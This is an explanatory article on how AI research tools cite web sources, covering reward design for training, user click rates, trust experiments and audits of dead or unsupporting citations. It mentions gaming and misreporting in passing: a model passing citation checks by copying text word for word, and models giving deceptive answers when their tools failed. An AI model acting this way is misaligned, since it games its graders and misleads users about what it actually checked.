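Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of scores. At each of DR Tulu's 4,000 training steps, the model answered 32 questions eight times each, for a total of about a million answers. WebGPT's reward model could score answers automatically, but only after people had made thousands of ten-minute comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used questions that software had generated, along with their answers, from a database of facts.

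Human raters take even longer to compare long reports. When Shao and colleagues tested OpenAI's deep research on their scientific questions, its reports contained about 80 citations on average. At one minute per citation, a rater would need two hours and forty minutes to compare two reports. A rater with ten minutes would have to judge mostly by appearance, and training on those judgments would reward reports that look well sourced.

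More time doesn't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. Fulford said that she and her colleagues didn't necessarily know whether the model's medical work was accurate when they read it, and that they were glad to see experts verify it. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, because a grader can check whether the model's answer matches the known one without understanding the subject.

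These are good reasons to use known answers where they exist, but many research questions have none. Training on short-answer questions still seems to help with long reports. All the training questions for the larger of Zhang and colleagues' models had short answers, but its score on a separate test of long reports rose from 37.5 before reinforcement learning to 39.3 with the answer-only reward or 42.0 with the citation reward. The graders scored qualities such as depth and readability, but not whether the citations supported the text.

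Rubrics can cover open-ended questions, but writing them requires knowing what a good answer contains. Shao and colleagues had a model write rubrics with and without search results. Of the items written with search results, 56% required something specific, such as a particular finding, compared with 22% of those written without. Most of the items written without search results only required the report to discuss a topic, which a model can do with a vague or invented sentence. Training with a single general rubric for all questions barely changed the average score, from 54.7 to 54.8.

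The grading model mattered less. When the researchers used the small open model that DR Tulu had started from as the grader, 1,000 steps of training still added 4.4 points to the average score, compared with 5.7 when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models did the grading. The grader could use rubrics that the model didn't have while writing, based on retrieved documents and a comparison of several attempts.

A fixed rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of, whereas a rater comparing two WebGPT answers could also object to unforeseen ones. Shao and colleagues therefore had a model read the answers produced during training and add new items to the rubric. In a small experiment with one question, which asked for a survey of research on retrieval, some answers contained Python code. The original rubric did not penalise this, so the model added items that did, and such answers became less common.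 The same method can catch cases where the model being trained passes automatic citation checks by copying retrieved text word for word, which makes every claim match its source.

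## Who checks the sources: from paid raters to users

OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors to read the references before comparing two answers, and trained the model on their judgments. ChatGPT users also get links, but they aren't paid to open them and usually want to use the answer rather than grade it.

### Checking as a job and as an option

Nakano and colleagues took several steps to make the contractors careful. Candidates first completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked that work by hand. Contractors were paid by the hour, so they didn't earn more by skipping the references to finish a comparison sooner. The researchers also surveyed contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks and asked which shortcuts they used. The vast majority of respondents enjoyed the work, though a significant minority found it repetitive. Late in the project, the researchers made it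 mandatory to compare the amount of unsupported information, which had been optional in most comparisons until then.

OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to open the cited sources, but checking them is optional, and users get the same answer whether or not they check.

If a result looks wrong, users can try to correct that answer by asking ChatGPT to search again with a specific source, date or location, according to OpenAI's help page. The page does not state whether OpenAI trains its models on users' complaints about sources or on which sources they open, as it did on contractors' judgments. OpenAI does collect some opinions on search, since it reported in June 2025 that users in testing preferred a new version. But users can prefer an answer without opening any of its links, so training on such preferences would teach the model little about whether the sources support the answer.

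### How often people open a source

Three studies recorded what people did with their mouse. *Investigating Click Behaviors* observed ordinary browsing, while the other two gave people a task.

- *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed one month of web browsing by 900 people in the United States. It looked at visits to Google's AI Overviews.
- Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website where each participant asked ten questions of their own. ChatGPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers added links from a separate web search.
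- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The students had to judge whether the answers were accurate, but the instructions did not mention references.

| Study | System | People | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Google AI Overviews | 900 | Clicking on a cited source | About 1% of visits |
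| Ding and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 with added links | 197 who saw citations | Pointing at a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | ChatGPT | 12 | Pointing at a reference | About 22% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | ChatGPT | 12 | Clicking on a reference | About 12% |

The rates differ partly because the tasks did. The students had a reason to check, and ChatGPT still had the highest rates of the nine systems. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway, giving most systems average scores above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to establish a rate for ChatGPT's users in general. The 1% figure comes from the normal use of far more people, but many Google searches are trivial, and people may bring harder questions to ChatGPT.

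People who don't click citations may still check the answer in other ways. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some survey respondents described searching Google for reputable sources that agreed with the answer. Another asked someone, or looked the matter up, when something seemed off. One respondent objected that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". The complaint is fair, because the product's main attraction is that it saves people from reading several pages.

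Users can also question the chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, one entirely from ChatGPT and the other from four chatbots including ChatGPT. A language model classified each user's next message. When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, 28.7% of the time.

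That is far higher than the click rates, but it measures something else. Biswas and Lin counted only answers that users replied to, and one of their collections contains only conversations that people chose to share. The collections don't record clicks. And when a user asks "Are you sure?", the same system that made the claim answers the question.

Many answers in the conversations also appealed to authorities that users could not easily check. Of the answers with a checkable claim and an engaged reply, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the collections do not preserve every link that users saw. Still, a chatbot can write "according to the official notice" without giving the reader a way to open the notice.

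### What citations do to trust

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but that its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. They warned that *automation bias*, people's tendency to defer to an automated system's output, could lead to overreliance on WebGPT. The danger was greatest on questions unlike those in its training data, where WebGPT could make more mistakes than people do.

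In its 2023 plugin post, OpenAI emphasised the opposite effect, describing the chance to double-check an answer as "potentially mitigating" the risks of overreliance. The post included no measurement of this effect.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest of the experiments on this question. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 people in the United States answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They had collected the answers from Google's AI Overviews that January. They randomly divided participants into six groups, which all saw the same text. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw them with clickable references.

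Participants rated each answer on a 7-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score. References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. The effect on trust is probably real, because a gap that large appeared only about 3% of the time when the researchers randomly reshuffled the group assignments. But it is small, at about 1.5% of the scale's range. Highlighting doubtful statements in colour, sometimes alongside well-supported ones, had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.157 points.

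Li and Aral also tested bad references by making a second version of the answer to seven of the nine questions, replacing one link with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the reference group saw three of these altered answers. Trust in the altered answers was only 0.021 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Li and Aral concluded that references create trust even when they are invalid.

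The result supports that conclusion for an answer with one bad link among several, but does not show how people would react if every link were bad. For irrelevant pages alone, the estimated drop was 0.009 points with a standard error of 0.066, so the true effect could be larger than the whole benefit of adding references.

Participants who had references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks. If every extra click opened a link, they opened about one extra link for every three answers. Most of the extra effort came in the first few tasks. Yet Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed the bad links, even in the first task, when they looked hardest.

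The answer about inflation is the most worrying case. Google's system confused inflation with deflation and listed higher government spending and lower taxes among the policies for fighting inflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", a title that would have alerted an attentive reader to the mistake. Yet inflation was one of three subjects on which references significantly increased trust. This is only one answer, but it shows the overreliance that WebGPT's researchers had predicted, with a real error rather than one Li and Aral had fabricated.

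### Random links and a doubtful result

Ding and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked 303 participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant, so most of the increase in trust came from the first citation.

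The researchers gave some participants random links from other people's questions instead of the relevant ones. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, they found that citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but random links reduced that gain by 0.268 points. This seems to show that readers notice bad sources, which would contradict Li and Aral.

The design of the website makes that interpretation unlikely. Each citation appeared as a small number, and participants saw the web address only if they pointed at the number. Random and relevant citations looked the same until participants checked them, which they did for fewer than one answer in ten. Those few answers could have lowered the average by 0.268 points only if their own scores had fallen by about 2.7 points. But answers with random links that participants had checked still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below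 the average for all answers with citations. Participants also did not trust later answers less after checking a random link.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups contained somewhat different people. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten. Some people rate everything generously, so a few of them in one group can create an apparent effect. The same problem makes the 0.394-point gain less certain than the reported significance test suggests.

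Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked citations more often gave lower trust ratings. They interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but the data would also fit if people became more doubtful after seeing where a link led. If sceptical readers do most of the checking, citations give the least protection to trusting readers, who need it most.

### When citations help people catch mistakes

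Many answers are right, so higher trust is not necessarily a problem. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer. To measure it, researchers have to compare how people react to correct and incorrect answers, with and without citations.

Some experiments that did this support OpenAI's 2023 claim. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations were associated with less overreliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes what seems to be the same experiment and adds that sources helped people rely on the model when it was right.

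*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reported a similar pattern for a chatbot that analyses data. The chatbot's citations opened a floating window showing the steps and results of the analysis. With citations, people tended to judge correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than without any explanation. When a claim was wrong, citations also worked better than showing the program code, presumably because the window was easier to understand.

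Even physicians may be misled by citations they don't check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave physicians written cases and recommendations from a system that cites sources. It warns that apparent evidence can influence physicians even when the recommendation is wrong and no source could truly support it. The paper calls its estimates of harmful reliance imprecise because few recommendations were wrong and the study used ratings of how well the citations supported them instead of varying that support experimentally.

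These results are easier to reconcile if the benefit depends on reading the evidence. A floating window puts the relevant steps beside the claim, while a ChatGPT link may lead to a long article where the reader has to find one sentence. WebGPT's contractors had the passages in front of them and a reason to read them. A person who sees a link but doesn't open it becomes somewhat more confident in the answer without learning whether it is true.

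WebGPT's warning therefore applies to hurried readers, and OpenAI's 2023 claim to those who check the sources. The click rates suggest that hurried readers are much more common. The trust experiments suggest that citations sway them only slightly on average, but even a slight effect could mislead many people across a very large number of answers.

### The publisher's interest in the link

Nakano and colleagues presented references as an aid to raters and users. In its 2023 post on ChatGPT plugins, OpenAI added that citing sources also "gives credit back to content creators", and asked for ideas on how to drive more traffic to them.

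This purpose was much more prominent when OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024. The company named 14 publishing partners, including the Associated Press, Reuters, the Financial Times, News Corp and Condé Nast, and wrote that content owners would gain "new opportunities to reach a broader audience". In endorsements from partners, Pam Wasserstein, the president of Vox Media, expected ChatGPT search to attribute information better and expand publishers' reach, and Mathias Sanchez of Axel Springer wrote of new business models that would keep journalism "both trustworthy and profitable".

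OpenAI had two reasons to want good relations with publishers. It needed current material for its answers, and The New York Times was already suing it. A visible link gave publishers something in return for their material, but its value to them depends on how many readers follow it.

Evidence from Google is discouraging for publishers. If people click on a cited source in about 1% of visits to an AI Overview, about 100 of every 10,000 visits lead to clicks, and all the cited sites share those clicks. *Answer Bubbles* quotes an earlier finding that Google users are less likely to click on a link when a page has an AI summary.

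That comparison may exaggerate the effect of the summaries, because people looking for a particular website nearly always click on something, and their searches seldom produce a summary. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in each of seven countries, AI Overviews appeared for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of search with and without summaries. The 1% figure does not have this problem, but it does not show how many clicks the same pages would have received without a summary.

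ChatGPT may send readers to sources at a different rate, because its links look different and its users ask different questions. In its launch post, OpenAI promises publishers a broader audience and users answers for which they previously had to use a search engine. These goals conflict for both companies, because better answers give users less reason to visit the publisher.

Publishers can still benefit without a visit because the Sources panel displays their names and logos, but a site that depends on advertising or subscriptions gains much less from this than from a visit. A partnership may also bring publishers money or technology, though the launch post does not give the terms of any agreement.

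### When credit and checking conflict

Publishers and careful readers both benefit from a clear link to the page where the information first appeared. More links may also help both, because they credit more sites and seem to encourage checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 participants who saw five citations per answer checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. Some of that difference arose because the first group had more citations to check.

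Readers and publishers may want different amounts of the source shown. Readers can check a claim fastest if the supporting passage appears beside it, as it did for WebGPT's raters. Publishers may prefer a short preview that makes readers want to open the page. Ouyang and Narechania found that people hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, so a preview containing the right passage would probably lead to more checking. It might also further reduce publishers' traffic, since readers would have less reason to leave ChatGPT.

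They can also differ over which page to cite. Suppose a user asks about a new rule on pensions, and ChatGPT has found both the government's text and a partner newspaper's article about it. The official text is better evidence of what the rule requires, but the newspaper may explain it more clearly and has more to gain commercially from the link. If the article is behind a paywall, a citation credits the newspaper and may bring it a subscriber, but most readers cannot check the claim. OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT search do not show that it favours partners in such cases, but a partnership gives OpenAI a reason to do so that WebGPT's researchers did not have.

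Traffic is also a poor measure of whether citations help readers verify answers. A click from someone interested in the headline counts the same as a click from someone checking the claim. A publisher can be satisfied with either visit, even if the page doesn't support the answer.

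## How accurate the answers and citations are

Few readers open the links, so most depend on how often answers are correct and how often the cited sources support them. An answer can be correct even when its sources don't support it, and it can also repeat a source's error. OpenAI's published figures mostly measure factual accuracy. Outside researchers have also checked whether the links work and whether the linked pages support the statements.

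### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall and citation precision, the two scores that Shao and colleagues used for DR Tulu, are easy to work out by hand.

Suppose a user asks whether they can get a grant for a heat pump. The answer makes ten statements that need support and has twelve citations. Nine of the citations fully support seven of the statements. The other three are attached to two more statements but don't support them. The tenth statement has no citation.

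`citation recall = statements fully supported / statements needing support = 7 / 10 = 70%`

`citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations = 9 / 12 = 75%`

A developer could raise precision to 100% by deleting the three bad citations, but recall would still be 70%. Deleting the three unsupported statements as well would bring both scores to 100%. Cutting those statements might improve the answer or remove information the user needed.

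Neither score measures whether the answer is true or complete. A cited page can be wrong or out of date, and the statement without a citation can be correct. A link to a rumour site counts as full support if the site makes the same claim as the answer. Both scores can also be 100% when the answer leaves out that the grant scheme closed to new applicants last month.

The heat pump answer could go wrong in several ways, and some are much easier to spot than others.

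| Error | Example | What a reader finds on opening the links |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: the system misses the right page or relies on a poor one | It uses last year's rules | A page that supports the statement, perhaps with an old date |
| Attribution: the cited page doesn't support the statement | It cites an installer's home page for the size of the grant | No figure for the grant |
| Synthesis: the system combines or interprets its sources wrongly | It joins the national grant to a local scheme's income limit | Two pages that each support half the sentence |
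| Omission: the answer leaves out something important | It doesn't mention that the scheme has closed | Nothing wrong |

Citation recall and precision are best at catching attribution errors. A strict check of the whole sentence would also catch the synthesis error, but it might not catch the old rules or the missing closure.

### Dead and invented links

The crudest attribution error is an invented web address, which software can look for. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from OpenAI's deep research and nine other systems. The links came from the systems' answers to DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English.

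When a link failed, the researchers searched for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy. Otherwise, they classed it as hallucinated, because the page had probably never existed.

| System | Links tested | Invented | Stale | All dead links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
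| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |

OpenAI's deep research gave about 41 links per task. At its error rates, a typical report would contain one or two invented links and about three links to pages that had disappeared. Google's deep research invented links nearly four times as often, even though its reports scored among the highest on the benchmark for quality.

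These systems date from 2025. Rao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 with search on expert-written questions from 32 fields, and 8.5% of its 83,736 links were dead. Reddit, which supplied 18.2% of the links, limits automated checks, so the researchers tried some of its links by hand and counted them all as working. Counting them all as dead would raise the rate to 26.7%, but the spot checks make a rate that high very unlikely.

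The split between invented and stale links is less certain than their total. Rao and colleagues call their rate of invented links a lower bound. However, a real page that the archive never copied also counts as invented, which raises the estimate.

Oddly, none of the roughly 109 dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues infer from this that the models did not get these addresses from search results, but it would also happen if the links included extra text, such as a tracking code, that the archived addresses lacked. Some of the pages behind the stale links may have disappeared after the model read them, because the researchers tested reports that others had collected earlier.

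Dead links are also the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker and let three models use it to correct their own answers to 435 questions. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The 16.0% is higher than the earlier figure because this test used a smaller set of questions and the checker's own categories. The checker could not classify another 19.7% of GPT-5.1's links, often because a site blocked it or had a paywall. In an earlier trial, 7.5% of the links from the much smaller GPT-5 nano were still dead because it kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged.

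### Working links that don't support the statement

For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers gave 14 models a search agent and told them to write reports with citations, using questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. They checked the links and also compared the reports' statements with the pages they cited.

Software split each report into sentences, matched them to their citations and fetched the cited pages. A language model then checked whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers adjusted the check for factual support after reviewing 50 to 100 of its results by hand.

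| Model | Working links | Pages on the right topic | Pages that support the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a working page, usually on the right topic, but by this measure fewer than half of the pages supported the statements they were cited for. This is the most worrying result in the audits, because a reader can see at a glance whether a page is on topic but not whether it contains the right figure.

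Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", which is misleading. A statement failed if the cited page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. A true statement with a poor citation therefore counts as a failure, and GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% does not mean that more than half of its statements were false.

The method may also make the citations look worse than they are. If a passage had one citation at the end, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support. The judge also considered each citation separately, so if a sentence drew on two pages that each supported half of it, both citations could fail. That sentence would count as fully supported under citation recall, which is measured using all of a sentence's citations together.

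The model may also have missed evidence further down long pages. It received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words, when judging the topic, and the same limit may have applied when it judged support.

The sample also seems smaller than the paper suggests. The paper describes a set of 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 attempts and exactly match 30 attempts per model. Small differences between the models therefore mean little, but the gap between how often citations are on topic and how often they support the statement is far too large to be due to chance.

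GPT-5.2 is the model OpenAI named when it updated deep research in February 2026. But Onweller and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in their own agent, so the 58.8% is not a score for deep research in ChatGPT, which has its own training, tools and instructions.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested two of the models with seven different limits on how many times they could use their tools. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the statements at five of those limits.

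| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to a page on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mixed up facts while trying to combine more and more sources. If so, these are synthesis errors, also the most common kind of false statement WebGPT's researchers found in its answers.

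The scoring method could account for part of the fall. A model that has searched for longer can write sentences that draw on several pages, and a judge that checks one citation at a time may fail them. The model can also find details deep inside long documents that a judge with a short extract would not see. These problems would affect the two models to different degrees, so the much steeper fall for GPT-5.4 may reflect how it writes and cites as much as how it handles information.

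In OpenAI's own chart, by contrast, deep research passed more expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. Both results can be right, because a longer search gives the model more chances to find the answer to a hard question but also more material to cite badly. The longer search would probably help someone who wants a single fact, but someone who plans to reuse a whole report has more statements to check, and each may be less likely to have a good source.

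### How often the facts are wrong

OpenAI usually describes its newest models' errors relative to the previous model's. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* says the company reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. Without a starting rate, a reader can't tell whether the first improvement was from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

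Users can also gain less than the improvement in individual claims suggests. The Substack writer karozieminski, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, reported that its individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but that the chance of a response containing a mistake fell by only 3%. The reported explanation was that GPT-5.5 put more facts into each answer.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

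`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If errors are independent, an answer with ten claims and a 5% error rate per claim has a 40.1% chance of containing at least one error. If a newer model cuts the error rate by a fifth, to 4%, but makes twelve claims per answer, that chance is still 38.7%.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol and warns that these cases were much harder than ordinary use. The test therefore shows an improvement on known problems but doesn't measure how often users should expect an error.

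OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's announcement from the same launch, also reports scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, because OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the post that Astra was three times less likely to make them. The scores are therefore not a reliable guide to the error rate of web answers.

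### GPT-5 with the browser on

OpenAI published factual error rates for GPT-5 in August 2025. With browsing on, GPT-5 answered questions representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access then checked the answers for factual errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
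|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main, the faster version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A fall from 22.0% to 4.8% is a big improvement for users. But the exact rates depend on the grading model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with the grader on only 75% of the claims they checked. That is a lot of disagreement when the error rates being measured are all below 13%. OpenAI's staff looked at the disputed cases and found that the grader tended to spot more errors than the people did. This supports using the grader, but it doesn't show how many errors both missed. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

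These rates also don't isolate the effect of browsing, because a model with a browser may answer many questions without using it. OpenAI ran a better test by comparing the same models with browsing on and off. It asked them for biographies and for detailed answers about general concepts and about particular people, places and other things. The o3 model listed the claims in each answer and checked them online in batches of ten. The error rates below come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

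| Subject | GPT-5 thinking, off | GPT-5 thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Particular people, places and things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies for both models but only a quarter to a third of the errors about concepts. That fits the idea that retrieval helps most with details a model is unlikely to have learned well, such as the year somebody changed jobs.

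The choice of model mattered at least as much as browsing. GPT-5 thinking made fewer errors without the browser than o3 made with it, on all three kinds of question. If a new version of ChatGPT search gives more accurate answers, its citations may account for little of the improvement.

### PersonQA and an outdated answer key

OpenAI's main test of hallucination in the original deep research tool was PersonQA, a set of questions covering 18 categories of facts about people. OpenAI published the results in the tool's February 2025 system card.

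| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 86% | 13% |
| o1 | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 15% |

Deep research answered nearly every question and was wrong about 13% of the time. The hallucination rate of o3-mini was similar, but if both columns are shares of all the questions, it gave no definite answer to 63% of them and was wrong on about two-fifths of the rest.

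OpenAI acknowledged that the 13% was too high because some of the test's answers were out of date, but it did not publish a corrected rate. When asked about a well-known person's children, for example, deep research might correctly name more children than the answer key listed and be marked wrong. A fixed answer key becomes less reliable when the model can look up newer information than the key contains.

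The comparison with older models also can't show how much citations contributed. Deep research was a version of o3 with new training and heavy use of search, so it differed from GPT-4o in several ways. PersonQA scores only the answer, not its citations.

### Hard questions and misplaced confidence

BrowseComp, the benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts, comes from a 2025 paper co-written by Isa Fulford of the deep research team. By September 2026 the best models could answer most of the questions. OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, using each model's highest score at any effort setting. It ran the tests in its research environment or through its developer service, and noted that ChatGPT might give slightly different results.

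Scores have also risen on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Deep research, using a browser and Python, scored 26.6% at its launch in February 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools.

A model that scores 91.5% still gets 8.5% of the answers wrong, and the user has to recognise which ones. That would be easier if the model were well *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence would be right. A model can have high accuracy but poor calibration if it states its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. OpenAI's results table for Astra lists its accuracy on BrowseComp but not its calibration.

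When it launched deep research, OpenAI admitted that the tool often failed to convey uncertainty accurately and "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors". The first fault makes the second worse, because a reader is more likely to accept a rumour if the report presents it as settled and links to a page that repeats it. OpenAI expected both to improve quickly. Its launch post also promoted deep research's output as a "well-documented, verified answer", which is hard to reconcile with these limitations.

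The system card gives similar evidence from BBQ, a test of social bias in which the correct answer to some questions is "Unknown" because they don't contain enough information. Deep research got 63% of these questions right, compared with 97% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1. OpenAI attributed the low score to a tendency not to choose "Unknown", which it had also seen in o1-preview. BBQ doesn't test web research, but a tool that tends to guess instead of choosing "Unknown" is likely to put similar guesses in a report when its search finds little.

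Later models seem better at disclosing when they could not look something up. OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that needed web browsing or other tools, then disabling the tools or making them return errors. In the browsing version, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and GPT-5 thinking 11%. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that search was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did, with both at their maximum reasoning effort. These tests use complete tool failures, which are easier for a model to detect than a search that returns plausible pages but misses the important one.

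### What the answer leaves out

Checking an answer's claims against its references doesn't show readers which facts the answer left out. If it doesn't mention that the heat pump scheme has closed, the user would notice only if they already knew or repeated the search they had hoped to avoid.

Suppose a chatbot named only the children listed in the outdated PersonQA answer key and cited an old magazine profile. The page would exist and support every name, but the answer would still omit a child. OpenAI's staff discovered the omission in the key only because they compared it with a more complete answer. An ordinary user who sees only the chatbot's answer would have no reason to suspect that a name was missing.

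The audits have the same limitation. Onweller and colleagues' judge compared each sentence with the page it cited, so a report could leave out the strongest evidence against its conclusion and still get a perfect score. It could also cite rumours instead of official sources without lowering its score, as long as the rumours matched the text.

A model can also lower its error rate by saying less. In OpenAI's test on ChatGPT conversations, the faster version of GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it also made 13% fewer correct claims per answer. These averages don't show whether the lost claims were padding or useful warnings. Publishing the number of correct claims beside the error rate, as OpenAI did, is still useful because the error rate alone would favor a model that gave vague answers.

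Measuring omissions properly requires a list of what a good answer should contain. Zhang and colleagues had such lists for their training questions because they built each question from a known chain of facts. For an open question such as "Should I get a heat pump?", someone has to decide what belongs on the list and may leave out something important.

Users could find some omissions more easily if research tools showed the evidence they had set aside. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and report contradictions rather than leave them out. In the heat pump case, the tool might have read both the old rules and a notice of the closure. If its report had shown the conflict, the user could have resolved it quickly.

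This wouldn't help if the search never found the notice. Restricting deep research to trusted sites could make that more likely, because the notice might be on a site the user hadn't thought to include. The report would then have excellent sources and no sign that anything was missing.

### Why these figures can't be compared with WebGPT's

Most comparisons between WebGPT's results and newer ones are invalid, even when the numbers look alike. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, and 58.8% of GPT-5.2's citations passed Onweller and colleagues' check. The first figure measures how often WebGPT's answers beat a person's, while the second measures how often citations supported the claims they were attached to. An answer with several bad citations could still win a comparison if the other answer was worse.

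TruthfulQA and PersonQA scores aren't comparable. A model that declines to answer still counts as truthful on TruthfulQA but loses accuracy on PersonQA, so a higher score on one isn't evidence of progress on the other.

The judges also differed. WebGPT's contractors worked from saved passages, while Onweller and colleagues used a language model that checked the cited pages directly. The two could have reached different verdicts on the same answer.

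The underlying models also improved greatly between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A modern chatbot might beat WebGPT on a factual test without opening a web page, so its higher score would not be evidence that browsing or citation had improved.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. In the WebGPT study, browsing helped GPT-3 answer more trivia questions, and four years later OpenAI found that browsing reduced errors in GPT-5's biographies. Both results support the claim that retrieval helps a model get facts right. But the sizes of the two gains can't be compared, because obscure trivia and biographies leave different amounts of room for improvement. To measure progress since 2021, researchers would have to give WebGPT and a current system the same questions and web pages, and have the same people judge the answers and references.

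## Whether citations help people supervise a more capable model

An answer's citations can all be correct even though it leaves out the most important evidence. When a paid rater trusts such an answer, the mistake has wider effects than a single user's would, because the rating becomes training data and the model learns to write more answers of that kind.

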